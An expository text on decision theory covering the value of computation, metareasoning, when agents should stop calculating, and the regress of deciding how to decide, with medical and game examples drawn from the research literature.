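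The critics think many participants misunderstood the experiment. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment under the same title, pointed out that 75 percent made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 percent, the typical participant valued mirrors correctly but still showed the usual pattern in lotteries. Simonsohn added on the blog Data Colada that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 more than a 90 percent chance of the same amount, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies. Random answers can also produce the fourfold pattern. Someone who picks a price at random for a 10 percent chance of $25 will usually pick one that is too high, because most of the prices on the list are above the lottery's expected value of $2.50.

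In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that the questions were there to teach people the rules. Participants had to correct each error before going on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. The critics' result also depends on using medians. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of each mirror differed significantly from the correct value in the direction of the usual pattern, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries was about as strong as before. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, Oprea also argued that careless valuation is what mirrors should measure.

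That last point is fair if people value real lotteries just as carelessly, but the difference in incoherent answers suggests that Oprea's participants were unusually careless. The averages are also weaker evidence than Oprea suggests, because they would be wrong in the predicted direction even if most people valued a mirror correctly and a minority answered at random. Careless answers could also produce the correlation, since someone who answers carelessly in one version will probably do so in the other.

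*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more than 4,000 participants, supports the critics' point about confusion. The study examined aversion to small risks and the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure gain to a gamble but switch to the gamble when the chances of both fall by the same factor. Some versions of the experiments emphasized that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and the researchers checked whether people had understood each task. Among people who weren't confused, both patterns remained strong in the risky tasks but were much weaker in the riskless ones. The study didn't test the fourfold pattern, so it doesn't settle the dispute over Oprea's results.

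In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that riskless sums can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who created the theory, based it partly on how people perceive things such as brightness and temperature, and expected it to describe irrational choices. On this view, difficulty would help explain the patterns the theory describes. Oprea largely agrees in his replies, and says the experiment supports one traditional reading of prospect theory, in which it describes mental shortcuts rather than tastes.

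The evidence shows that difficulty can produce choices that look like attitudes to risk, at least in people who are confused or careless. This doesn't establish that difficulty explains most apparent attitudes to risk, since they persist in people who understand the task and value riskless sums correctly. Difficulty may also affect the attitudes themselves. In *Simplicity and Risk*, Puri (2025) found that people demanded more compensation for risk when a lottery was more complex, and interpreted this as a preference for simplicity rather than a mistake.

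This is a problem for anyone who measures utility with gambles, as Horvitz and Rutledge did. The risk of death that a patient says they would accept may depend on how hard the question is, as well as on how much they want to be cured. An analyst could check by asking the question in several ways, including versions that involve no risk, before using the answer in a calculation.

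## When to stop calculating and act

An agent can improve its estimates by simulating more lives, looking further ahead or splitting its states more finely, but each improvement takes time or effort. An exercise in Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* about choosing between two turns seems to imply that the agent should never start calculating, since calculating first is worse than immediately taking the better turn.

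Having the operation now is worth 2.459 quality-adjusted years, and having it after a week of calculating is worth slightly less. But a patient who hasn't done the calculation can't simply choose the better treatment, because they don't know whether that means staying or having the operation. If they toss a coin, they can expect 2.417 years, the average of the two values. A perfect calculation would raise this to 2.459, so it is worth doing if it loses the patient less than 0.042 of a quality-adjusted year, or about 15 days.

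### What a calculation is worth

Suppose an agent has an estimate of each option's expected utility. If it stops now, it takes the option with the highest estimate. One more calculation may change the estimates, and the agent can average over the results it might get, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. The value of computation is then

(average highest estimate after the calculation) − (highest estimate now) − (cost of the calculation).

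A calculation that can't change the choice has an expected gain of zero, and its net value is that gain minus the utility lost by doing it. Suppose the operation has the highest estimate now and will still have it whatever the result. The result may raise or lower the operation's estimate, but the average of the possible new estimates equals the present one, so the agent expects the same utility from choosing after the calculation as from choosing now. If some results would change the choice, the expected gain is positive. It can never be negative, because the agent could always ignore the result.

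We found that the operation is better with any quality weight from 0 to 1 for a disabled year, so a patient who is sure of everything else gains nothing by working out how bad disability would be. Suppose instead that the patient is unsure of the risk of dying in surgery and thinks it is equally likely to be 8 or 12 percent. The two treatments break even at about 13 percent, so the operation is better in both cases and the patient gains nothing by looking up the true figure. Now suppose the possible figures are 5 and 15 percent. The average is still 10 percent, so the operation still looks better, but at 15 percent it is worth only 2.322. A patient who knew the risk was 15 percent would stay and gain 0.053 of a year. There is a one in two chance that the risk is 15 percent, so looking it up gains 0.026 of a year on average, or almost ten days.

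In 1966, Ronald Howard used this method to value facts that an agent could pay to learn. Matheson (1968), in *The Economic Value of Analysis and Computation*, applied it to analysis itself. The analyst sets up the main decision problem, compares several ways of analysing it in more detail, and picks the most economical. I. J. Good independently proposed the same idea in 1968 for controlling the search in a chess program. He distinguished Type I rationality, which ignores the time and effort of thinking, from Type II, which takes them into account.

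In the 1980s, computer scientists began to build programs that had to act under time pressure, and they took up the question of when to stop calculating. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* separated how much a computation improves a decision from the computation's drawbacks. One drawback is delay, and another is that a doctor may not understand the reasons for a program's recommendation. When delay does enough harm, a rough method can be better than a complete analysis.

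Metareasoning is reasoning about which calculations to do and when to stop. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) treated each step of a game program's search as a decision, just like a move. Their program chose the steps with the highest estimated value. It soundly beat a standard search program at the board game Othello while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both programs scored positions in the same way.

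### How many lives to simulate

An observer who knows the true values of the two treatments can calculate how much a patient would gain from simulating more lives. The gain is the increase in the chance of a correct choice multiplied by 0.084 years, the amount the patient loses by choosing wrongly. The results below use separate random numbers for each treatment.

| Lives simulated for each treatment | Chance of a correct choice | Gain in healthy time | Gain per extra simulated life |
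| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 0 to 100 | From 50% to 59% | 2.9 days | 21 minutes |
| From 100 to 1,000 | From 59% to 77% | 5.5 days | 4.4 minutes |
| From 1,000 to 10,000 | From 77% to 99% | 6.6 days | 32 seconds |
| From 10,000 to 100,000 | From 99% to almost 100% | 6 hours | 0.13 seconds |

Going from 100 to 10,000 lives for each treatment gains 0.033 of a year of healthy life, or about 12 days. This requires 19,800 extra lives in total, so it is worthwhile only if each one takes less than about 53 seconds of healthy life to evaluate. A computer is easily fast enough. A patient who needed a minute to imagine each life should stop sooner, or use shared random numbers so that fewer lives are needed.

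The patient can't produce this table, because it depends on the operation's true lead, and a patient who knew that would have nothing left to simulate. The patient needs a prior, which says how likely they think each possible lead is before simulating anything. Suppose it is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ = 0.2. After n simulated lives for each treatment, the patient shrinks the estimated lead toward zero, as in the correction for the optimizer's curse. Before the simulation, the standard deviation of this corrected estimate is

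s = τ² / √(τ² + 3.52² / n).

The patient will have the operation if the corrected estimate is positive and decline it if the estimate is negative. The average gain over choosing now is s / √(2π), or about 0.4s. With 100 lives, s is 0.099 and the gain is 0.039 of a year, or 14 days. With 10,000 lives the gain rises to 0.079 of a year, and learning the exact lead would raise it only to 0.080.

Simulation is worth much less if the patient starts out confident that the operation is better. Suppose their prior for the operation's lead has a mean of 0.5 and the same standard deviation as before. Simulating 100 lives for each treatment is then worth about a tenth of a second of healthy life, because the result would almost never change the patient's choice. Even learning the exact lead would be worth only three and a half hours.

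A patient who is wrongly confident about the treatments will also wrongly conclude that checking is pointless. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, lists this as a limitation of the whole approach. An agent needs a model of what its calculations might reveal, and if the model is wrong, the agent may choose the wrong calculations.

### Calculating as a series of decisions

An agent rarely chooses between one calculation and none. It can do one, look at the result, and decide whether to do another. Hay and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the list of results so far. In each state, the agent can do another calculation at a fixed cost c, which leads to a new state at random, or it can stop and take the option with the highest estimate. If N is the number of calculations it does, the best strategy maximizes the average of

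(highest estimate when it stops) − c × N.

They prove that the best strategy's average number of calculations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. The value of perfect information is how much the agent would gain on average by learning the options' true values without calculating. Calculating can't gain more than this, and the best strategy can't do worse than stopping immediately, so the average loss from calculating, c times the average number of calculations, can't exceed the value of perfect information. If simulating a life uses up a minute of healthy life, the patient with the open-minded prior should simulate at most about 42,000 lives on average, and the confident patient at most 211.

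This limits only the average number of computations. The actual number has no limit in an example from Hay and colleagues, retold here with drugs. An old drug works for half of all patients. A new one works for either one third or two thirds of them, with equal probability. The agent gets a utility of 1 if the drug it chooses works and 0 otherwise. It can simulate patients taking the new drug, but each simulated patient subtracts 0.005 from its utility.

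Each success doubles the odds that the new drug is the better one, and each failure halves them, so only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures matters. At this cost, the best strategy is to continue until one number is two ahead of the other, when the odds are 4 to 1. Two simulations achieve this with probability 5/9. Otherwise the agent has one success and one failure and is back where it started. (Hay and colleagues give the probability of returning to a tie as 1/3, but it is 4/9.)

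The agent needs 3.6 simulations on average, well below the theorem's limit of 16.7, but in about 1 in 3,300 runs it needs more than 20. By the 20th, simulating has lowered its utility by 0.1, more than the 0.083 that perfect information was worth at the start. It should still continue, because stopping would not recover that loss and the next simulation is as useful as the first.

### Looking one calculation ahead

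Finding the best strategy means considering every series of results that might follow. A common shortcut is to value each calculation as though it were the last. In the drug example, an agent using this shortcut would run the first simulation. A success would raise the new drug's estimated chance of working from 1/2 to 5/9, and a failure would make the agent choose the old drug. The average gain is therefore 1/36, or about 0.028, well above what the agent loses by running the simulation.

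The rule then stops, whatever the first result was. After a success, the new drug looks better. Another success would confirm this, and a failure would only bring the two drugs level, so no single result can give the agent a reason to switch. The same is true in reverse after a failure. An agent that stops here gets 0.523 on average after a deduction for calculating, compared with 0.532 for the best strategy and 0.5 for not calculating at all. It misses almost a third of the possible improvement because changing its choice would take at least two more results.

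Russell and Wefald had already shown that the one-step assumption does not hold in general, although their Othello program did well with it. Hay and colleagues prove that the rule can err only by stopping too early, because whenever it calls for another calculation, the best strategy also continues. They also prove that stopping is best if the rule would stop now and in every state that could follow.

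The second result sometimes limits the number of simulations. Suppose the new drug's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the old drug's rate is λ. The best strategy then runs at most λ(1 − λ) / c − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost by running each one. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.001, the limit is 247 simulations.

A better shortcut, the "blinkered" rule, considers any number of further calculations, but only about one option at a time. In tests with 25 options, it clearly outperformed the one-step rule, which quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change the choice.

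The best calculation also depends on options that the agent isn't examining. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probabilities. Examining either option reveals its value but lowers the agent's utility by 0.2. The agent already knows the value of a third option, C. If C is worth 0, the agent should examine A first. Examining B first wouldn't change its choice, because even at 0.25, B would be worth more than C or the average of A. If C is worth 1, the agent should examine B first, because it could switch to C if B turned out to be worth only 0.25.

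Hay and colleagues also used estimates of the value of computation in a program that plays Go on a small board. The program used these estimates to choose which first moves to simulate, stopped when another simulation seemed worth too little, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With a budget of 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64 percent of its games against a version that used only UCT. The improved stopping rule mattered less with much smaller or larger budgets, because stopping early leads to bad moves when there are too few simulations, and saving some for later has little benefit when there are plenty.

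The value of an action can also depend on calculations the agent will make later. Sezener and Dayan imagine two rooms, one with two boxes of money and one with five. The agent has to choose a room and then take one box. If each box is equally likely to contain any amount from nothing to $100, both rooms are worth $50 to an agent who must pick a box blindly. If the agent can look inside all the boxes in the chosen room before picking one, the room with two boxes is worth about $67 and the room with five is worth about $83.

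In *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, Sezener (2018) points out that a chess player who is short of time may ignore a complicated move because there won't be time to think through what follows. The same move might be excellent for someone with another hour on the clock. Sezener and Dayan therefore calculate two values for each action, one for an agent that will do no further calculations and one for an agent that will resolve all its remaining uncertainty. For any number of calculations in between, the true value lies between these two.

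### Information that doesn't help

Estimating the value of a calculation is difficult, so an agent might instead choose the calculation from which it expects to learn the most. Information theory measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit if yes and no are equally likely, and less if the agent can already guess the answer.

Tuisov proves that this rule can be almost arbitrarily bad, even if the agent counts only information about which decision is best. Suppose a patient must choose a hospital room and a drug. The two rooms are equally likely to be the quieter one, and choosing the wrong room loses the patient 0.001 of a quality-adjusted year. One of the two drugs has a 90 percent chance of being the right one, and choosing the wrong drug loses the patient a full quality-adjusted year. The patient has time for one calculation, which can settle either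 question.

Settling the room question provides 1 bit of information, while settling the drug question provides only 0.47. Although half of all guesses about the room are wrong, settling that question saves only 0.0005 of a year on average, or about four hours. Settling the drug question saves 0.1 of a year, or five weeks. The room calculation is therefore worth 200 times less, even though it provides more information. Making the rooms more alike would reduce its value further without changing the amount of information.

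Information does put an upper limit on value. Let I be the information that a calculation provides about the best decision, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats), and let M be the greatest possible loss from a wrong decision. If the loss depends only on which decision is best, Tuisov shows that the calculation gains at most

M × √(I / 2)

when the agent acts right after it. The limit for the drug calculation is about 0.40 of a year, four times its actual value. An agent can therefore use the formula to rule out calculations that provide very little information. It can't use it to choose among the rest without considering what is at stake.

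### Stopping in a medical emergency

In an emergency, the time a doctor spends calculating delays the patient's treatment. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) describes a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a mechanical ventilator quickly, or her heart may stop. If she is only in mild distress, a ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a high risk of dying of something like pneumonia. So the doctor should use it only if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold.

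Their program calculates this probability from a Bayesian network of 37 medical variables. In one version, it splits the calculation into 144 smaller problems and solves them in order, starting with those likely to matter most. After each one, it has upper and lower limits on the probability. Each problem takes 12 seconds on their computer, so solving all 144 would take almost half an hour. But the gap between the limits typically halved every 36 seconds, so the program can predict how much further the gap will narrow if it continues.

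Suppose, using invented utilities, that immediate death is worth 0 and the woman's life before the emergency is worth 1. Ventilation gains 0.3 if she is in respiratory failure and loses 0.3 if she isn't, so it is the better choice when the probability of respiratory failure is above 0.5. The limits on that probability are now 0.2 and 0.6. Horvitz and colleagues assume that every value between the limits is equally likely, so the program acts on the midpoint, 0.4, and recommends against ventilation.

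After another 36 seconds, the limits will be 0.2 apart, with a midpoint between 0.3 and 0.5. None of these midpoints is above the threshold, so a program that looks only 36 seconds ahead will stop. But after 72 seconds, the limits will be 0.1 apart and the midpoint could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.55. If all these positions are equally likely, the recommendation has a one in six chance of changing. The average gain is 0.0025, or 2,500 micromorts, so the program should continue if a delay of 72 seconds loses less than that.

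Horvitz and Rutledge tested this approach in Protos, the program whose utilities came from the future life lottery. Protos repeatedly estimates the value of calculating a little longer, minus the loss from the delay. It continues while that net value is positive, then recommends the best treatment given its current midpoint.

In one case, Protos had to decide whether to recommend a dangerous ventilation treatment. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the treatment, as a complete calculation would have done. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, Protos continued for 40 seconds. By then the upper limit on the probability had fallen below the threshold, so no further calculation could have changed the answer.

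In another case, a patient had very low blood pressure and a racing heart, and might have had heart failure or a loss of blood volume. Protos calculated for 115 seconds and recommended treatment for heart failure. In its model, the utility of correctly treating heart failure after t seconds was proportional to e^(−0.001t), so if the delay began with the calculation, it reduced that utility by 11 percent. Horvitz and Rutledge then changed the case so that the patient's blood pressure was even lower, which raised the rate of loss from 0.001 to 0.008 per second. A delay of 115 seconds would now have reduced the utility by 60 percent. Protos stopped after 30 seconds, with a loss of 21 percent, and made the same recommendation.

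Protos responded sensibly to urgency in these cases, but that doesn't show it would have helped real patients. Rutledge, an emergency physician, supplied the medical judgements behind the utilities. Other algorithms could solve these networks faster than Protos's method. Horvitz and Rutledge used the slower method because its limits narrowed predictably, and they expected the approach to be most useful for larger networks.

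Horvitz and Rutledge also found several problems with looking only one step ahead. Sometimes the estimated value of continuing fell to zero or below and later became positive again, so a program that stopped at zero would have stopped too soon. At other times it stayed positive for several steps while the patient's expected utility kept falling. Greater urgency could even make Protos calculate for longer. As delay makes a treatment less useful, the disease must be more probable to justify treating it. If this threshold moves along with the limits on the probability, the decision remains close and further calculation keeps looking worthwhile. Horvitz and Rutledge therefore began looking two or more steps ahead.

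### How long people plan

*Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning* (Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people choose their calculations well. It models planning as a series of mental operations that build a decision tree, and it assigns each operation a penalty. The best strategy maximizes the expected utility of the resulting plan minus the total penalty.

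Suppose a traveller can take any of three routes. Each is equally likely to gain or lose them 10 points, and examining a route to find out which uses up 1 point. The traveller should examine one route and take it if it gains points, because no other route can be better. If it loses points, they should examine a second. If that loses points too, they should take the third without examining it, since they would take it whatever they found. This strategy earns 6 points on average, compared with 4.5 for examining all three routes and 0 for choosing without examining any.

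Callaway and colleagues used mouse-tracking to follow people's planning as it happened. People adapted their planning to the environment, broadly matching the best strategy, and no single rule of thumb matched their behaviour in the same way. An earlier paper, *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, describes two similar experiments, one comparing people's planning steps with the model and the other testing the model's predictions about how strategies should change with the environment's structure.

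People also departed from the best strategy in systematic ways, and Callaway and colleagues suggest that unidentified cognitive limits might explain this. That may be right, but it needs independent evidence, because almost any way of planning is optimal if one can assume whatever cognitive limits would make it so.

### How long language models reason

A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers also has to stop at some point, since every extra word takes time and computing power. Researchers have trained models with a reward based on the value of computation, which weighs how much reasoning improves the answer against the resources it uses.

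Suppose a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.1 points if it writes 1,000 words of reasoning first. On an easy question, the reasoning raises its chance of a correct answer from 95 to 97 percent, so it averages 0.95 points by answering immediately and 0.87 by reasoning first. On a hard question, the reasoning raises the chance from 20 to 70 percent, so it averages 0.20 points by answering immediately and 0.60 by reasoning first. With enough practice on both kinds of question, the model can learn to reason only about the hard ones.

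The trainer knows the correct answers to the practice questions, so they can measure the benefit of reasoning much as the observer did for the two treatments. Unlike the patient, the model can learn from this practice, which gives it something like a prior for new questions, although the prior may be poor for questions that differ from those in training.

The reward also has to reflect the stakes. Schwarz mentions that artificial agents often choose how precisely to calculate, and that more effort is worthwhile when a lot is at stake. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the reward does not favor thinking longer about a drug dose than about an equally difficult quiz question.

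## Deciding how to decide, and where that ends

A patient can use the value of computation to decide how many lives to simulate, but calculating that value also takes time. The patient could first calculate whether doing so is worth the time, but the same question then arises about that calculation, and so on, which philosophers call a regress.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, quotes an early version of the problem from Savage, who imagined someone risking money on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires this person to act on everything that follows from what they know, so they should compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for such costs without paradox.

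Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, describes the regress as a series of ever larger decision problems. For the two treatments, it begins like this:

- Level 0 contains the two acts, staying and having the operation.
- Level 1 adds methods for choosing between the acts, such as tossing a coin or simulating 100 lives for each.
- Level 2 adds methods for choosing among the level 1 methods, such as estimating how much each would improve the choice.
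- Level 3 adds methods for choosing among the level 2 methods, and so on.

If a choice is rational only when the agent also chose its method of deciding rationally, then choosing that method requires another rationally chosen method, and so on without end.

### Acting, costs and justification

The regress combines three problems that need different answers. One is that an agent who had to finish deciding at each level before starting on the level below would seem never to act. But people don't have to consciously choose a method before they use it. Someone can toss a coin, for example, without first deciding to decide that way. Thorstad points out that the levels describe the decision an agent faces, not necessarily how the agent thinks about it.

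Another problem is that the time spent on each level adds up. If each level takes half as long as the one below, even infinitely many levels take only twice as long as the first. But if each takes at least an hour, the total grows without limit and eventually outweighs the possible benefit, which is limited. The patient with the open-minded prior would gain at most 0.080 of a year, or about 700 hours, by learning which treatment is better, so if every level uses up an hour of healthy life, they should stop before the 700th. Thorstad notes that the effort needed for each further level rises rapidly and the benefits soon shrink, so in practice they should stop much sooner.

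The last problem is justification. Suppose the patient stops at level 2. If justifying the method used there requires reasoning at level 3, then justifying that reasoning requires level 4, and so on. This problem remains even if the patient decides quickly and with little effort. A patient who tosses a coin avoids endless thought but still has no reason to believe that it was a good way to choose.

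### Choosing calculations can be hard too

Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that the higher levels of the regress, where an agent chooses how to decide, can be very hard. If they were always easy, an agent could find the best method exactly with little effort, and the regress would matter less.

One of their examples is a newspaper company that wants to improve its delivery routes in three cities before 5 a.m. It knows exactly how much money any given amount of computing time would save in each city. With five hours of computing time, it can save at most 2.5 units of money, for example by spending three hours on one city and two on another. With six hours, the whole plan changes, because the company can save 4 units by spending all six on the third city.

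Deciding how to divide limited computing time among calculations is NP-complete in general. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by reduction from the knapsack problem, where the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A calculation that gives nothing until it is nearly finished is like an item that one must pack whole or leave behind. The problem is easy if every calculation has diminishing returns from the start, but many algorithms have a setup phase that produces no improvement.

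This is a fairly mild kind of hardness. A computer can try all 45,451 ways to divide 300 whole minutes among three cities. Even with many cities, it can build the best plan one city at a time unless the number of time steps is enormous.

The next problem involves uncertainty about what a calculation or test will reveal. A robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three sites, or not dig.

| Option | Utility if it finds the metal | Probability of finding it | Time to test the site |
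| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold | 5 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Silver | 3 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Copper | 2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The tests for silver and copper are always right, while the test for gold is right 14 times out of 15. With five units of time, the robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next. Otherwise, it should test for copper. This plan is worth 2.28 on average, compared with 2.25 for the best plan that starts with copper, 2.23 for the best that starts with gold, and 1.5 for digging without tests.

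Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding which option to test first is NP-hard, even if every option has at most one test, each test has two possible results, and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1. Choosing an option after the tests is much easier, because the robot just takes the one with the highest expected utility.

Their third problem is like that of a doctor who must identify a disease with certainty but has time for only a few tests. Choosing the tests is NP-hard even if each disease determines the result of every test. If the results are partly random, the choice is PSPACE-hard, and so at least as hard as planning with hidden states.

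These results concern exact answers in the worst case, and Conitzer and Sandholm say they don't intend them as an argument against metareasoning. An agent can still use a rough rule, such as looking one calculation ahead. Conitzer and Sandholm also suggest developing "meta-metareasoning" algorithms to control the metareasoning, which would add another level to the regress.

### Continuing the regress past infinity

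Lipman accepts that there are infinitely many levels and asks whether a single model can include them all. In his example, an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows the number and the rule, which together determine the prize's value, but hasn't worked out whether the number is prime. Lipman therefore treats the agent as uncertain between two states, "prime" and "not prime", even though one of them contradicts arithmetic. A computation removes states that the agent had wrongly considered possible.

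Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the number is prime. The $200 prize, which they win only if it isn't prime, is then worth $80 on average, so without further thought they should take the guaranteed $100. With a free test, the agent would get $100 when the number is prime and $200 when it isn't, or $140 on average. But the test costs either $10 or $60, with equal probability. Buying it without asking the price is worth 140 − 35 = $105 on average, since the average price is $35. Asking the price first takes $5 worth of time. If the price is $10, the agent buys the test and expects 140 − 10 = $130. If it is $60, they take the $100. The average is $115, or $110 after subtracting the time spent asking. The agent may also be unsure how long asking will take, which would add further options.

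Lipman identifies everything the agent is unsure about in the current options, adds every way of finding out more to the list of options, and then repeats both steps. He is looking for a list that these steps no longer change, because it already includes every way of resolving the uncertainty about the options on it.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't always produce such a list, even after infinitely many levels. Each option on the combined list comes from some numbered level and can address only questions that arise below that level. But a procedure could address a question from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on, possibly without limit. This procedure belongs to no numbered level, so it isn't on the list. Adding it raises new questions, such as how much computation it takes, so the steps have to start again.

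Lipman therefore adds transfinite levels, which come after all the numbered ones. There is an upper limit, possibly infinite, on how many different sequences of computations and results a procedure can lead to. Lipman chooses a series of levels so long that no procedure within this limit can use questions from arbitrarily close to the end of the series. Every procedure then belongs to some level before the end, so the list is complete. The proof also requires a limit, again possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single computation can depend on.

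Real agents don't need the transfinite levels. Lipman shows that the ordinary levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and depends on finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and if every procedure has a maximum number of steps. Any real computer with a deadline meets these conditions.

The modeller uses these levels to find a complete description of the agent's options, so the agent doesn't have to think through any of them. Lipman argues that, given that description, we should assume the agent takes whichever option seems best to them, because nothing outside that description could explain their choosing one they consider worse. An economist can therefore say without contradiction that an agent has limited rationality and chooses the best method.

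However, the theorem shows only that the list of options is complete, and a complete list may not have a best option. In the example, the first three levels offered $100, $105 and $110. If the next levels offered $112.50, $113.75 and so on, approaching $115 without reaching it, there would always be a better option.

The model also takes the agent's perceptions as given. A patient who wrongly believes that tossing a coin is the best way to choose a treatment, and therefore tosses one, fits the model. Lipman acknowledges that perceptions may be badly wrong and that his theorem doesn't explain where they come from. The theorem is about how to model agents, and gives the patient no reason to trust their own view of which method is best.

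In 1988, Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser asked when the regress of deciding how to decide converges. It converges if every level of deliberation above some point leads to the same act. For example, a patient considering an operation may not know whether to use Bellman's recursion or a simulation of 100,000 lives. If both lead to the operation, the patient doesn't need to choose between them.

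This would be a good reason to stop, but it is hard to guarantee. According to Thorstad, Mongin found in 2000 that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same act in every possible state of the world. Such an agent would have the operation whether the surgical risk was 5 percent or 50. Thorstad objects that this is usually irrational because it ignores the evidence.

### Leaving the choice to a designer

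Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid asking the agent to choose its own calculations. They ask which program would do best on the agent's machine. Let M be the machine and E the range of situations it may face, with their probabilities. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of everything that happens if the machine runs program l. A program l* is bounded-optimal if

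V(l*, M, E) ≥ V(l, M, E) for every program l that M can run.

V already includes the effect of time spent thinking, because a slow program acts late. Some program always meets this standard if the machine has finite memory. For example, a computer with 8 megabytes can hold 2^67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best average results in tournament chess. Nobody knows which one, but it exists, whereas a program that plays perfectly within the time limit might not.

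Russell and Subramanian find the best program in some simple cases. The designer has several procedures, each with a known running time and an expected utility for the act it recommends. If the deadline is known, the best program runs the procedure with the highest expected utility among those that can finish in time. If utility instead falls at a constant rate as time passes, it runs the procedure with the highest expected utility after subtracting the loss from its running time.

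If the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can be better than running only one. Suppose a quick procedure takes two minutes and recommends an act worth 0.6 on average, while a careful one takes five minutes and recommends an act worth 0.9. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten minutes, and having no answer by then is worth 0. The quick procedure alone is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the careful one alone 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Running the quick one and then the careful one is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57.

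In a simulation of a letter-sorting machine, the best series of neural networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network when letters arrived at the ideal rate. With 40 networks to choose from, there are about a trillion possible series, even if each network must be more accurate than the one before it. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm finds the best series in roughly a million steps, so choosing one is easy for the designer in this case.

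The designer must still find the program. Russell and Subramanian concede that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when there are many more kinds of program to consider. The designer also has to decide how long to search, so the regress has moved from the agent to the designer.

Moving the problem to a designer does help, because the same work can serve many decisions. A week of design work that gains each patient an hour of healthy life is worthwhile after 168 patients. The designer can also use a faster machine to make up for what they don't know, such as the deadline. They can run the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on. If some other program would finish in t seconds, the series includes one that is at least as good and needs less than 2t. All the runs up to and including that one take less than 4t, so a machine four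 times as fast would finish them within t. But the program still needs a signal that the deadline has come, or a preset standard for when its answer is good enough.

A patient who chooses once can't spread the effort in this way. The definition also has an odd result for a single known situation, because the bounded-optimal program for the two treatments then outputs "have the operation" without calculating anything. Calculation is useful only if the program must deal with different situations. Suppose the operation is better by 0.084 of a year for half of all patients and worse by the same amount for the other half. A program that always recommends it loses 0.042 of a year per patient on average, while one that simulates enough lives to be right 95 percent of the time loses only 0.004. Whether a program is bounded-optimal therefore depends on the situations the designer has in mind, and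 the patient may not know which of these they are in.

### Thinking well and acting badly

A good method can still lead to a bad act. Thorstad calls this the problem of rational irrationality, the other paradox in the paper's title. In the paper's example, someone booking a hotel takes the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. Simon called this kind of search "satisficing". It saves a lot of time and usually finds a decent room, but the person may reject an excellent $100 room six miles away and book a barely acceptable one for $149. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when thinking takes more effort than it is worth.

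The same thing can happen with the two treatments. Suppose a patient has time to simulate only 100 lives for each treatment, using separate random numbers. This may be the best available use of the time, yet about 41 percent of such patients will choose to stay. Is staying a rational choice?

One strategy that Thorstad reviews, the "way of indirection", counts a choice as rational if it came from a rational method. Simon held a view of this kind. It can also deal with the regress of deciding how to decide, if we judge every lower level by the best option in a complete model such as Lipman's. Thorstad objects that we could then never criticize an act or a belief separately from the thinking behind it. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Experiments suggest that people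 sense they may be wrong, since they take longer and feel less confident than with similar puzzles that have no tempting wrong answer. Thorstad argues that the way people decide when to check their quick answers can be rational even though it lets some errors through. On this account, people may manage their thinking well and still end up with an irrational belief.

The example is less clear than Thorstad suggests. Someone who senses an error and could check the answer in five seconds has arguably managed their thinking badly too. The patient's case is a better example, because simulating many more lives could take more effort than it is worth.

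The other strategy, the "way of weakening", requires an act only to be good enough. Staying gives the patient 97 percent of the value of the operation, so it might be good enough. Thorstad objects using the philosopher Michael Slote's example of someone who sells a house for a satisfactory price although they could get more with no delay or risk. It is hard to see why turning down the extra money would be rational. Jon Elster applied this strategy to the regress, proposing that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad replies that satisficing also involves choices, such as how high to set the standard and in what order to look at the options, so the regress continues.

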